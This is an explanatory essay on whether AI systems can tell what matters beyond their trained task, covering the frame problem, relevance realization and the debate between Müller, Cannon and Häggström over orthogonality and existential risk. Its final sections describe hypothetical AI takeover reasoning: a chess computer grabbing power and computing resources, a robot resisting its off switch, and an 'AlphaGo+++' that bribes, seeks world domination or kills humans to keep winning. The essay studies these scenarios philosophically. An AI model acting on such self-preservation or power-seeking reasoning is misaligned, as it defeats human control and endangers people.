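# Domain-specific and general intelligence: can AI tell what matters outside the task it was trained for?

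## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how many kinds of task they can handle. A narrow system does one task, or one family of closely related tasks: it plays Go, or it recognises speech. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from very varied data, and people use it for many tasks. According to a common view of current AI, this difference is smaller than it looks. The view has three parts:

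- (A) The systems are specific to a domain, meaning a set of tasks that share their objects, rules and measure of success.
- (B) People must tell the systems beforehand what matters.
- (C) The systems can therefore find new means, but not new ends.

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) gives the example of an adult playing chess with a young child. The adult could win easily, but may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important comes up. A chess program has no representation of either reason. It takes the position on the board as input, ranks moves by how much they help it win, and outputs a move.

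A programmer could add a setting that makes the program lose narrowly to beginners, but it would be the programmer who thought of the child, which is consistent with B. The program might also find a sacrifice that no grandmaster has ever played, but it would still be a way of winning at chess, which is consistent with C.

The whole view looks right for chess programs. The dispute is about general-purpose models, for which some parts of the view can be true while others are false. For example, if a model did any job in any field when a person asked, but never did or suggested anything unasked, A would be false of it and C would be true.

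Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, accepts all three parts of the claim and applies them to language models too. He classes every existing system, from Go programs to OpenAI's GPT models, as domain-specific. Before an AI system can improve a school or a city, he argues, people have to agree on what "better" means, and for social questions reaching that agreement is most of the work. People also decide what the system represents. A ride-hailing platform represents the car, the price and the driver's rating, but probably not whether the driver is happy, which would matter to a union. Rehak is just as firm about goals, noting that when engineers first called machines "autonomous", they meant that the machines had more flexibility about means, while goals and rules still came from outside.

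His case for A is the weakest of the three when applied to language models. He grants that people can use them in all kinds of sectors, but objects that their answers are often wrong and that it takes knowledge of the context to tell. This objection concerns reliability, and being unreliable in many fields doesn't make a system specialised in one. *Just aware enough* (2026) also describes most current systems as specialised, citing work from 2022. That may well be correct as a count of systems, but it leaves open what the broadest of them can do.

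### What people choose before training starts

B and C both depend on what people fix in advance, so it matters how training works. A modern model is a neural network, a very large formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the network receives an input and produces an output. A training objective scores the output, either as a loss, which training pushes down, or as a reward, which training pushes up. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and the process repeats. Nobody programs the patterns that the network ends up using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers might come to detect edges and whose deeper layers might come to detect faces.

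For a chess program that learns in this way, the input is a position and the reward is the result of the game. A language model's training begins with a stage called pre-training. The input is a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next fragment of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the word that came next, the usual loss is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, on selected examples, by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, or by rewarding correct answers in areas where correctness can be checked, such as mathematics and code.

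People make many decisions before the loop first runs. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, lists twelve kinds of decision that a practitioner must make at a minimum, including the type of network, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, the loss function, when to stop and how to evaluate the result. He says a typical applied project has fifty or more separate settings, but gives no source. Developers also collect and filter the data. Kriuk thinks that general-purpose models have changed people's role less than is often supposed, because someone still writes the prompt, chooses the examples for further training and decides which documents the model should consult.

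In one sense B is true of every system, because people choose the training objective. But chess programs and language models differ in whether choosing the objective also means telling the system what matters. A chess program is trained to win, and winning is also how its success is measured. A language model is trained to predict the next word, an objective that doesn't specify any particular task. But the text it learns from includes advice to parents, stories in which an uncle loses a game on purpose, and arguments about whether he should have. The model may therefore bring up the child's feelings without any developer having listed them as something to consider.

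A defender of B can reply that people did tell the model, in bulk, by writing all that text and then having raters reward the considerate answers. This is fair up to a point, but it makes B a thesis about where knowledge comes from, and by that standard most adults were also told beforehand about letting children win.

### Narrow and general, by degrees

The founders of AI research in the 1950s and 1960s largely wanted to build something like human general intelligence, but the systems that reached practical use were narrow. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes how the original goal came to be called "Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). Goertzel chose the term as the title of a book of research papers that came out in 2005, partly because it echoed the "general intelligence" that psychologists associate with IQ tests. People noticed only later that the physicist Mark Gubrud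 had used the term in 1997. A conference series spread it from 2006 onwards, and "narrow AI" became its opposite. Goertzel recognises a narrow system by the need to reprogram or reconfigure it after a small change in the context or the required behaviour.

He also classed the language models of 2023 as narrow, though broader in scope than any individual human mind. He thought they covered tasks with examples on the internet but could not generalise to very different contexts. He called such systems "closed-scope". This version of A is more careful than the one that compares a chatbot with a chess program, but it is harder to test because the test requires a task unlike anything in the training data.

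Researchers disagree about where narrow AI ends and general AI begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts both image generators and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI, because people can adapt such models to related tasks like finding binding sites or designing peptides. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead gave image generation and protein-structure prediction as examples of narrow capabilities in their 2023 Levels of AGI framework, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

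Their framework is also useful because it separates how general a system is from how skilled it is. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of their table that lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as "virtuoso" narrow systems, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, is in the general column but at the lowest level, about equal to an unskilled person.

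The table has only two columns for breadth, though, so it hides most of the variation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in five steps, and grade autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of a system's goals separately. The history of game programs suggests that using steps is right. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* (If Anyone Builds It), a web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that Deep Blue could not play even checkers, whereas a variant of the method behind AlphaGo went on to excel at chess and Atari video games. The training method had become more general, though each game still needed its own training run. The page proposes judging generality by how much a system can learn, and compares two newcomers to a town. One memorises the route to each shop she needs.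 The other studies the map, which takes longer at first but lets her find places she has never been to.

Goertzel agrees that all intelligence, including human intelligence, is limited in its generality, but he suspects that broad and narrow systems differ in kind. He calls this the "core AGI hypothesis". Any score for generality also depends on which tasks it includes. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, note that Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks without explaining why, while other definitions require a machine to be able to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. They regard such choices as judgements about what is worth doing, which measurement cannot settle.

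### Four meanings of "a new end"

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal because it serves another goal. Someone who denies that machines can find new goals may be denying any of four abilities.

The most modest is setting a subgoal. An adult who wants the child to enjoy the afternoon decides to keep the game close until the last few moves, which is a new aim that serves the old one. Müller and Cannon retell a more extreme case from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a computer with the goal of playing the best possible chess works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would help, and tries to get them. This would surprise its owners, but everything the machine did would still be for the sake of chess. Defenders of C can accept both cases, since they regard subgoals as means.

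Goal inference is working out a goal that someone else has already set but not stated. The child's mother says only "play something with him", and the adult gathers that she wants the boy happy and out of the kitchen. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a technique for this, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and reconstructs a reward function that would explain it.

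Task proposal means choosing a new problem to work on. Without being asked, the adult puts the game aside and suggests that they try to place eight queens on the board so that none attacks another.

Goal revision is changing a final goal after reflecting on it. Suppose the adult has always wanted to win for its own sake, even against children, but stops wanting this after thinking about it. Goal revision is the most demanding of the four, and it is easy to read into the original example, which may not involve it. An adult who lets a child win may have wanted a pleasant afternoon from the start. In that case winning was only a subgoal, and dropping it changed no final goal.

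A system can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, an inverse reinforcement learning program infers goals but doesn't propose any. A script that generates random chess puzzles does propose tasks, in a minimal sense, without any model of what people want. The claim that a system "cannot find new ends" is therefore too vague to be true or false until someone specifies which ability they mean.

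Noticing a consideration that the task description left out is different from revising a goal. A consideration is a fact that counts for or against doing something. Suppose the adult smells smoke midway through the game. Stopping requires no new goal, because the adult already wanted the house not to burn down. The smell changes the frame, which is the set of facts and options that a reasoner takes into account. People also sometimes revise a goal without having learned any new fact. The frame problem, an old difficulty in AI, is how a reasoner could tell which facts belong in the frame without checking all of them.

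### Which evidence bears on which part

The best evidence for A is transfer, a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. An experimenter trains a system on one task, then compares its performance on a different task with that of a copy that did not get the training. High scores on many different tasks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model's training data may be broad enough to include something like each of them, as Goertzel's idea of a closed scope implies. A small change to the rules or the board is often enough to show what a narrow system has learned.

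People choose the data and the training objective, and no experiment is needed to establish this. Experiments can test the part of B about the finished system, which is whether its users must also spell out what matters. Researchers can withhold the goal and see whether the system works it out. They can also state the goal, mention a fact that complicates it without saying that the fact matters, and see whether the system takes it into account.

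C needs different evidence for each meaning of "end". An agent's plans and actions can reveal subgoals, and games without instructions test goal inference. Research questions that systems have come up with can be evidence of task proposal, provided that someone competent judges whether they were worth asking and checks how much of the choice a person had already made. Goal revision is much harder to observe. If a system starts to behave differently, it may have a new final goal or a new subgoal under the old one, and the behaviour can look the same in both cases. Much of the argument about goal revision has therefore been philosophical, and has concerned what a capacity for widening the frame would bring with it.

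## Why working out what is relevant is hard: the frame problem

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of AI, were trying to get programs to deduce the results of their actions from sentences describing the world. They found it easy to write down what an action changes, but not to write down everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how any reasoner can tell which facts are relevant. Part B of the claim about AI depends on the answer, because if a machine can't work out relevance for itself, someone has to tell it what matters beforehand.

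### What an action leaves unchanged

Suppose a robot arm moves and paints toy blocks, and its program contains two rules:

- After the robot moves block *x* onto *y*, *x* is on *y*.
- After the robot paints block *x* with colour *c*, *x* has colour *c*.

Block A is red and sits on the table. A robot paints it blue, then puts it on block B. A is obviously now blue and on B, but the robot's program can deduce only that A is on B, because its rules for painting and moving don't exclude the possibility that moving a block changes its colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem* uses a similar example to introduce the simplest remedy, which is to add rules, called frame axioms, that state what an action doesn't change. Here, the program would need one axiom stating that moving a block doesn't change its colour and another stating that painting a block doesn't change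 its position.

The number of extra rules grows quickly as a program includes more actions and properties. A program with 10 actions and 20 properties has 200 pairs of an action and a property. If each action changes two properties, 20 of those pairs are effects, and the other 180 each need a frame axiom. Adding one more property could require up to ten more. In general, *M* actions and *N* properties need almost *M* × *N* frame axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged.

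People seem instead to assume that a thing has stayed as it was unless they have reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this default, the "common sense law of inertia", because in it a new premise never removes an old conclusion. A program that had concluded that a moved block keeps its colour could not withdraw that conclusion after learning that the robot had dropped the block into paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a default. McCarthy's version, circumscription, selects descriptions of events with as few exceptions to the default as possible.

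Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a simple story in which the obvious way of using such logics fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. On the natural reading, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the victim dies. On another, it somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Each reading has one exception to inertia, so minimizing exceptions alone doesn't rule out either one.

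Later methods also dealt with this. Ray Reiter's method uses one axiom for each property, under which the property holds after an action if the action brings it about, or if it held before and the action doesn't end it. The blocks program would then need 20 of these axioms instead of the 180 frame axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved. But *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) still linked 2024 language models' mistakes about actions to this problem and to related classic ones.

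### From unchanged facts to relevant ones

Reiter's method works once a programmer has listed the 20 properties and said which actions affect them. A household robot would have far more to keep track of. Suppose it takes a cup out of a cupboard. The cup has moved and the temperature of the room hasn't changed, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot would catch this if it checked all its beliefs after every movement, but that would take far too long if it knew as much as a person does. McDermott described a quicker strategy, letting sleeping dogs lie, in which the program updates only the facts that an action directly concerns, but a robot using it might lose track of the spoon.

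Daniel Dennett's essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates the problem with a story about three robots. The first robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb, and the bomb goes off.

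Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. This robot proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, then starts on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, and the bomb goes off while it is still working.

The designers then give a third robot a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant, and this bomb goes off too.

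The third robot has a test for relevance, but it has to apply the test to every implication, and the implications are endless. Ignoring the irrelevant ones saves it no time because it has to examine them first.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. He argued that nobody can mark off the relevant facts in advance, because any belief might bear on any other, as happens when scientists test theories. In the 1860s, a physicist's estimate of the Sun's age became evidence against Darwin's theory of evolution, which seemed to need much more time. Fast lookup doesn't remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone thinks to search for those two words.

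Fodor also pointed out that the law of inertia depends on which properties one counts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. By this definition, switching the fridge on or off changes a property of every particle in the universe. A sensible programmer would leave fridgeons out, but that is a choice someone makes before the program does any reasoning. Rehak's ride-hailing platform is a more realistic example of the same dependence, since it probably leaves out the driver's happiness.

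Which facts matter depends on the situation. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A programmer might try to specify the relevant facts for each situation, but the robot would still have to recognise which situation it is in. To do so, it must pick out the right features, and those depend on a wider situation that it must also recognise. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called this a regress of contexts. He and others thought that AI programs had avoided it only in narrow domains such as chess, where the facts that could matter were known from the start.

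McDermott answered that people don't foresee everything either. Beginners at chess regularly overlook consequences that they had all the information to work out, so perhaps a robot needs only rules of thumb that are good enough. Fodor replied that a rule of thumb still has to limit what the robot considers, and the question had been how to know where to set that limit. That seems right to me as a reply about explanation, but it is a weaker objection to building such a robot, since a reasonably good limit would be enough even if nobody could explain why it was set there.

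### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) makes the most sweeping recent argument that machines cannot deal with relevance at all. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, including the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, develop the argument further in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). "Relevance realization" is their term for a living thing picking out what matters from everything around it.

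The argument uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem is well defined, with a starting state, a goal state and a definite set of steps that might lead from one to the other. In a large world, most problems are not well defined, and information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. According to Jaeger, organisms live in a large world, while an algorithm's world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. People have already put all of that world into a definite format, however big it is, so the algorithm has "only one frame" and can never step outside it.

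Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why an algorithm could not turn a large world into a small one. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter in a situation. The features that matter in different situations also share no property that a program could search for. If the program treats choosing the features as another problem, it needs a definite set of options for that problem too, which it can get only by solving yet another one. Rules of thumb don't help, in their view, because an agent must recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can pick a suitable rule.

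Organisms can work out what is relevant because they have needs. A cell continually makes and repairs its own parts, and dies if it stops, so some things in its surroundings are good or bad for it regardless of what anyone else wants. Jaeger's example is a bacterium, which has evolved ways to tell nutrients from toxins. An algorithm has nothing at stake, because its owner can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting how it works. Jaeger concludes that nothing is relevant to an algorithm, and that more data or computing power won't change this. If artificial general intelligence ever arrives, he concludes, it will probably come from a biology laboratory.

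The Scientific American blog essay *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* also ties relevance to having something at stake. It contrasts reckoning, the manipulation of representations, with judgment, which requires caring whether the representations are true. If a coffee cup seemed to jump two inches into the air, a sensible person would not believe it, but would suspect that they had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk. The essay also argues that parents leave their children with adults because no set of instructions covers everything that could matter. A child left in charge might protest after a disaster that they had done everything they were told.

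The childcare example supports half of B by showing that people can't tell a system everything that matters beforehand, so a system that relied entirely on being told would be unsafe to leave in charge. The example doesn't establish whether current systems do rely on being told. The essay discusses image recognition, medical diagnosis and game playing, but doesn't mention language models.

### Does the argument rule out computation, or only rules?

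The regress and the appeal to needs support different conclusions. The regress starts only if a system must make another decision about what to consider before each such decision. It stops once the system takes a step without first deciding what to consider. The bacterium, for example, responds to some molecules and not others without consulting a definition of "nutrient", because natural selection favoured bacteria with receptors that respond this way.

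Training might stop the regress in a similar way. A neural network's weights determine how strongly each part of its input affects the output, so the network doesn't look up a rule about which parts to consider. For an input of a given length, the calculation takes a fixed number of steps. The network is still an algorithm in Jaeger's broad sense, so the regress doesn't show that no computation could pick out what is relevant. It is a serious problem for Dennett's third robot, which sorts implications one by one with an explicit test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes the philosophical problem as one of capturing relevance in sentence-like representations, though it notes that some philosophers think neural networks face it too.

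Dreyfus's preferred solution also suggests that rules were the main problem. He complained that an early generation of robots, which reacted directly to their surroundings without storing sentences about them, responded only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant. But he was impressed by Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which past experience forms attractors, patterns of activity that the brain tends to settle into. On this account, a physical system can respond to what matters without rules for it. The regress of contexts doesn't show whether a computer could do the same.

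Jaeger can reply that people choose a network's training objective, whereas a bacterium's receptors serve the bacterium's own survival. This is true, but it concerns whose goals a system serves, not whether the system can work out what is relevant to them. A vet can work out what matters to a sick cow without sharing the cow's needs. Perhaps the vet could never have learned to do this without having needs of some kind, but that claim about how the ability develops requires evidence. The argument from needs is more persuasive when applied to final goals. If nothing is good or bad for a machine, it is hard to see what reason of its own it could have for adopting a final goal, which would support part C of the claim in its most demanding sense.

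There is also a difficulty with the idea of a small world, because an input can have a definite format and still describe a problem that isn't well defined. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so in one sense its world is fully defined. But the English alphabet is also fixed, and people can use it to write about things that nobody had thought of when the alphabet took shape.

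Jaeger and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They accept that algorithms can simulate relevance realization, and argue only that no algorithm can capture all of it, because an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities around it continually reshape one another. They compare this to Gödel's theorems, which show that any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. The comparison is suggestive, but a simulation that leaves something out might still identify what matters in nearly every case people care about. They also say that every limited being, including a person, finds that part of the world escapes precise definition.

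They also say that algorithms can't solve problems that their rules don't already encode "explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" makes this claim very hard to refute, because a critic could say that anything a model identified was already implicit in the training data. A defender of B who says that people told the model everything in bulk has the same problem.

### How a model could learn what matters

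Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, offers an account of how language models come to treat some circumstances as relevant and others as irrelevant. He doesn't discuss the frame problem, but his account suggests an answer to part of it. He compares training to finding out which switch controls which light in an unfamiliar room by flipping one switch at a time. If a light changes, that switch makes a difference to it, and if nothing changes, the switch makes no difference.

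Text provides similar comparisons. A model might be trained on three sentences about translation: the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund", the English word "dog" translates to the French "chien", and the English word "cat" translates to the German "Katze". Predicting the last word correctly each time depends on both the animal and the language. If another sentence has "token" in place of "word" and still ends in "Hund", the model predicts better if it ignores that change. The weights start at small random values, so no word counts for much more than any other until training adjusts them.

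The same process could deal with the smell of smoke during a chess game. Imagine a collection of stories in which two people are playing and one of them smells something. In half the stories it is smoke, and nine times out of ten the next word is "stopped". In the other half it is coffee, and nine times out of ten the next word is "continued". The less common word follows in the remaining cases. A model that ignored the smell would do best by giving each word a probability of one half, for an average loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A model that took account of the smell could give the likelier word a probability of 0.9, and its average loss would be

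−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33.

Training therefore pushes the model to take account of smoke, though nobody has labelled smoke as relevant. If the stories also mention the colour of a player's jumper, and the colour makes no difference to what happens next, using it doesn't improve the model's predictions. Pietsch shows why 0.9 is the best probability to give. If a word follows in a fraction *y* of cases and the model gives it probability *x*, the average loss is −*y* ln *x* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *x*), which is lowest when *x* = *y*.

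Current models also avoid the third robot's delay. They use a mechanism called attention, which calculates how strongly each token in the input relates to others, however far apart they are, so no earlier step has to decide which tokens are worth comparing. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could take in 1,024 tokens at a time, and later models can take in 100,000 or more.

Pietsch's argument is theoretical, and he mentions several ways learning can go wrong. If two words always occur together in the training data, the model can't learn which one makes the difference. In the smoke stories, if an alarm always rang as well, a model might learn to respond to the alarm and then miss a fire when no alarm rings. Training can also settle on weights that are not the best possible. And some of what matters is missing from the text, such as what a speaker is feeling or what is going on in the room.

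Fodor would also object that a model trained this way learns what has usually mattered in situations people wrote about, whereas he worried about facts that nobody had thought to connect. A model might connect such facts by combining what it has learned, but this account of training gives no way to estimate how often. A model that has learned to predict what characters do when they smell smoke might still not mention the smoke when someone asks it only for the best chess move.

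In 2005, Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed a different solution, based on Baars's global workspace theory of the mind. In that theory, many specialist processes run at once, and some of their results enter a shared workspace, where all the others can use them. Each specialist responds to its own kind of information, so no central process has to check everything the mind knows for relevance. In Dennett's story, a specialist that kept track of what was resting on what could have put the fact that the bomb was on the wagon into the workspace as soon as the robot considered moving the wagon.

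This would make the search much faster, but something still has to determine which results get into the workspace. If the specialist with the strongest signal always won, a robot might attend to a ringing telephone and overlook the bomb. Evolution or learning would have to tune the competition, and how well the robot coped with a new situation would depend on how well that tuning carried over. Pietsch's account therefore complements the workspace fairly well, because it describes how a system that avoids checking everything could acquire its sense of what usually matters.

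### What would count as evidence

Jaeger would not accept good performance as proof that a machine can realise relevance, since he expects some algorithms to mimic it well. He would want a system that builds and maintains itself and has goals that come from doing so. But he also predicts that algorithms can't compete with people at tasks that require common sense in a particular situation, handling ambiguous or misleading information, or changing the frame of reference. Experiments can test this prediction, and it would be wrong if a model did these things as well as people do, even if he were right that the model has no needs.

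For Dreyfus and Fodor, the important evidence would be success across an open-ended range of situations. Success in a domain where someone has already listed the possible considerations would not impress them, however difficult the domain. The essay in Scientific American suggests a more specific test of whether a system suspects a mistake when given an impossible observation, like the jumping coffee cup.

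If models learn relevance from text, they should raise considerations that the user never pointed out, even in combinations unlikely to appear in the training data. Their answers should also stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes. It would count against this view if a model noticed smoke in familiar stories but missed it in an unfamiliar setting, or changed its advice because of the colour of someone's jumper.

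## Whether an agent can widen its view without questioning its goals

An adult who smells smoke during a chess game starts to consider something outside the game. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to widen the frame as an important feature of general intelligence, and they doubt that a machine could have it without being able to question its goals. If they are right, part C of the claim about AI is unstable, because a system that searched widely enough for new ways to reach its goals would also be able to find new goals.

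Their target is a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct it with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The first premise goes back at least to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward with some caveats in *The Superintelligent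 Will* (2012). He treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, with a possible mind at more or less any point, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. Without this premise, one could hope that any machine clever enough to escape control would also be wise enough to treat people well.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which is general intelligence taken further. In the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

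Decision theory gives a precise version of the instrumental kind. An agent compares its possible actions *a* by their expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where the sum covers every possible outcome *o*, *P* is the probability of that outcome given the action, and *U* is how much the agent values it. A cleverer agent has better probabilities or finds better actions, but nothing in the formula changes *U*. A weak chess computer and a strong one can both assign 1 to a win and 0 to a loss. Müller and Cannon note that this is a habit of the theory more than a necessity. They cite the philosopher Vassend, who observed that nothing in the mathematics forbids an agent from updating its utilities while leaving its probabilities alone.

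Using "intelligence" in two senses makes the argument invalid, just as it is invalid to argue that feathers cannot be dark because feathers are light and what is light cannot be dark. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't fix this, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part.

The obvious repair is to use the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. Someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and might stop. A machine that surpassed people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because programs already play Go better than any human and threaten nobody.

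### How a chess program could leave the board

A chess program has no information about anything except the 64 squares, not even what the pieces look like. Steve Omohundro's imaginary chess computer, which tries to secure electricity and computing power, is dangerous because it no longer treats chess moves as its only options. Müller and Cannon ask how it came to consider other options, since getting better at ranking moves would not give it the information that power cables exist.

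They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. He has to fight and stay alive, and that problem stays roughly the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events on the battlefield change what matters. She may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Calling both of them problem-solvers hides the fact that the soldier tries to do well within one framing of the problem, while the general has to choose among many.

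The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that nobody needs to build self-preservation into a robot, because a robot with orders to fetch coffee would realise that it can't do so if it is dead. Müller and Cannon reply that "realise" assumes the ability in question. They ask why a robot that can work out that its off switch is relevant to the coffee would stop before working out that it might be relevant to ask whether the coffee is worth fetching.

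To make the problem vivid, they imagine "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved Go program, and list the thoughts that it would have to be capable of if the argument for existential risk were sound. Four are supposed to be accessible to it:

- It could win by bribing its human opponent, so it should rob a bank to get the money.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances of achieving its goals.
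- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

Ten others are supposed to be inaccessible. Six are moral: winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, the program is responsible for its actions, keeping a promise is better than breaking it, stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, killing everyone has negative utility, and dominating the world may involve suffering and violate rights. The other four are about goals in general: some goals are better than others, some things are more important than winning at Go, consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and more overall utility is better than less.

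Müller and Cannon call the line between the lists arbitrary because nobody has explained how the program could think of everything on the first list but nothing on the second. To plan a bribe, the program would need to understand what its opponent wants and how she might react. If it understood people that well, it could presumably also understand why they disapprove of bribery.

Any good planner would need some of the thoughts on the second list. The thought that world domination may involve suffering is largely a prediction, which a machine would need to anticipate resistance. Consistency is useful for almost any goal, because an agent with inconsistent goals may undo its own work. But most of the other items involve ranking an action or a goal by some standard other than winning at Go. A defender of orthogonality can therefore draw a less arbitrary line, between predicting what would happen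 and caring about it.

Müller and Cannon do not rule this out. They suggest that there may be a continuum of kinds of intelligence, from strictly instrumental ones to ones that can consider any goal, and that some technical design might produce a "middle way". They also accept that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage, but conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence.

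### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal. Even ethical reasoning could help a paperclip maker, for instance by helping it predict what people will object to.

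Müller and Cannon considered four explanations of why a very intelligent agent might keep a strange goal. The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They thought all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

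Häggström also rejects the first and the last. An agent that couldn't reflect on its goals would lack an ability that people have, so it wouldn't be superintelligent. He uses "goal" to mean whatever an AI acts to achieve, so an AI that never acted on its revised goal would not have revised it.

He separates subgoals from final goals when considering whether an agent would reflect at all. A superintelligent agent would think about its subgoals constantly, because choosing them well is how it achieves anything. He says it is an open question whether it would also think about its final goal. People reflect on their lives more than other animals do, but he calls it a wild extrapolation to infer that a superintelligence would do so even more. The answer could depend on how people design the system.

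His main argument is that an agent would judge any new goal by its current one. If something prompts a paperclip maximiser to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it will judge "better" by the number of paperclips, because that is still its goal. Keeping the goal would nearly always lead to more paperclips than switching, so the machine keeps it. Bostrom and others call this tendency goal integrity, and they expect it in agents with almost any final goal.

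There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the machine's source code and gives it an ultimatum. If it adopts ecosystem preservation as its final goal, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, in Sweden. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The machine calculates that agreeing leads to more paperclips, and rewrites its goal. This is a real change of final goal, but instrumental reasoning produced it. (Häggström adds that the example may fail under functional decision theory, a controversial approach intended partly to make agents immune to blackmail.)

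The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". This answer is consistent, but if every change of mind on reflection shows that the earlier goal wasn't final, then no agent, human or machine, can revise a final goal in that way. C would then be true of machines, but for a reason that applies to every agent.

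### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström responds to the AlphaGo+++ lists by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A proposition is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can think about whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. He says that all the moral propositions on the second list are weakly accessible to a superintelligent program, because people can think about them and the program can do whatever people can.

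A proposition's strong accessibility doesn't always increase with an agent's intelligence. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the proposition is false. The same could apply to "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal". If a program's only goal is to win Go games, "negative utility" means fewer wins. "Everything else being equal" holds the number of wins constant, so the killing has a utility of exactly zero. The proposition is therefore false, and the program would reject it because it is intelligent.

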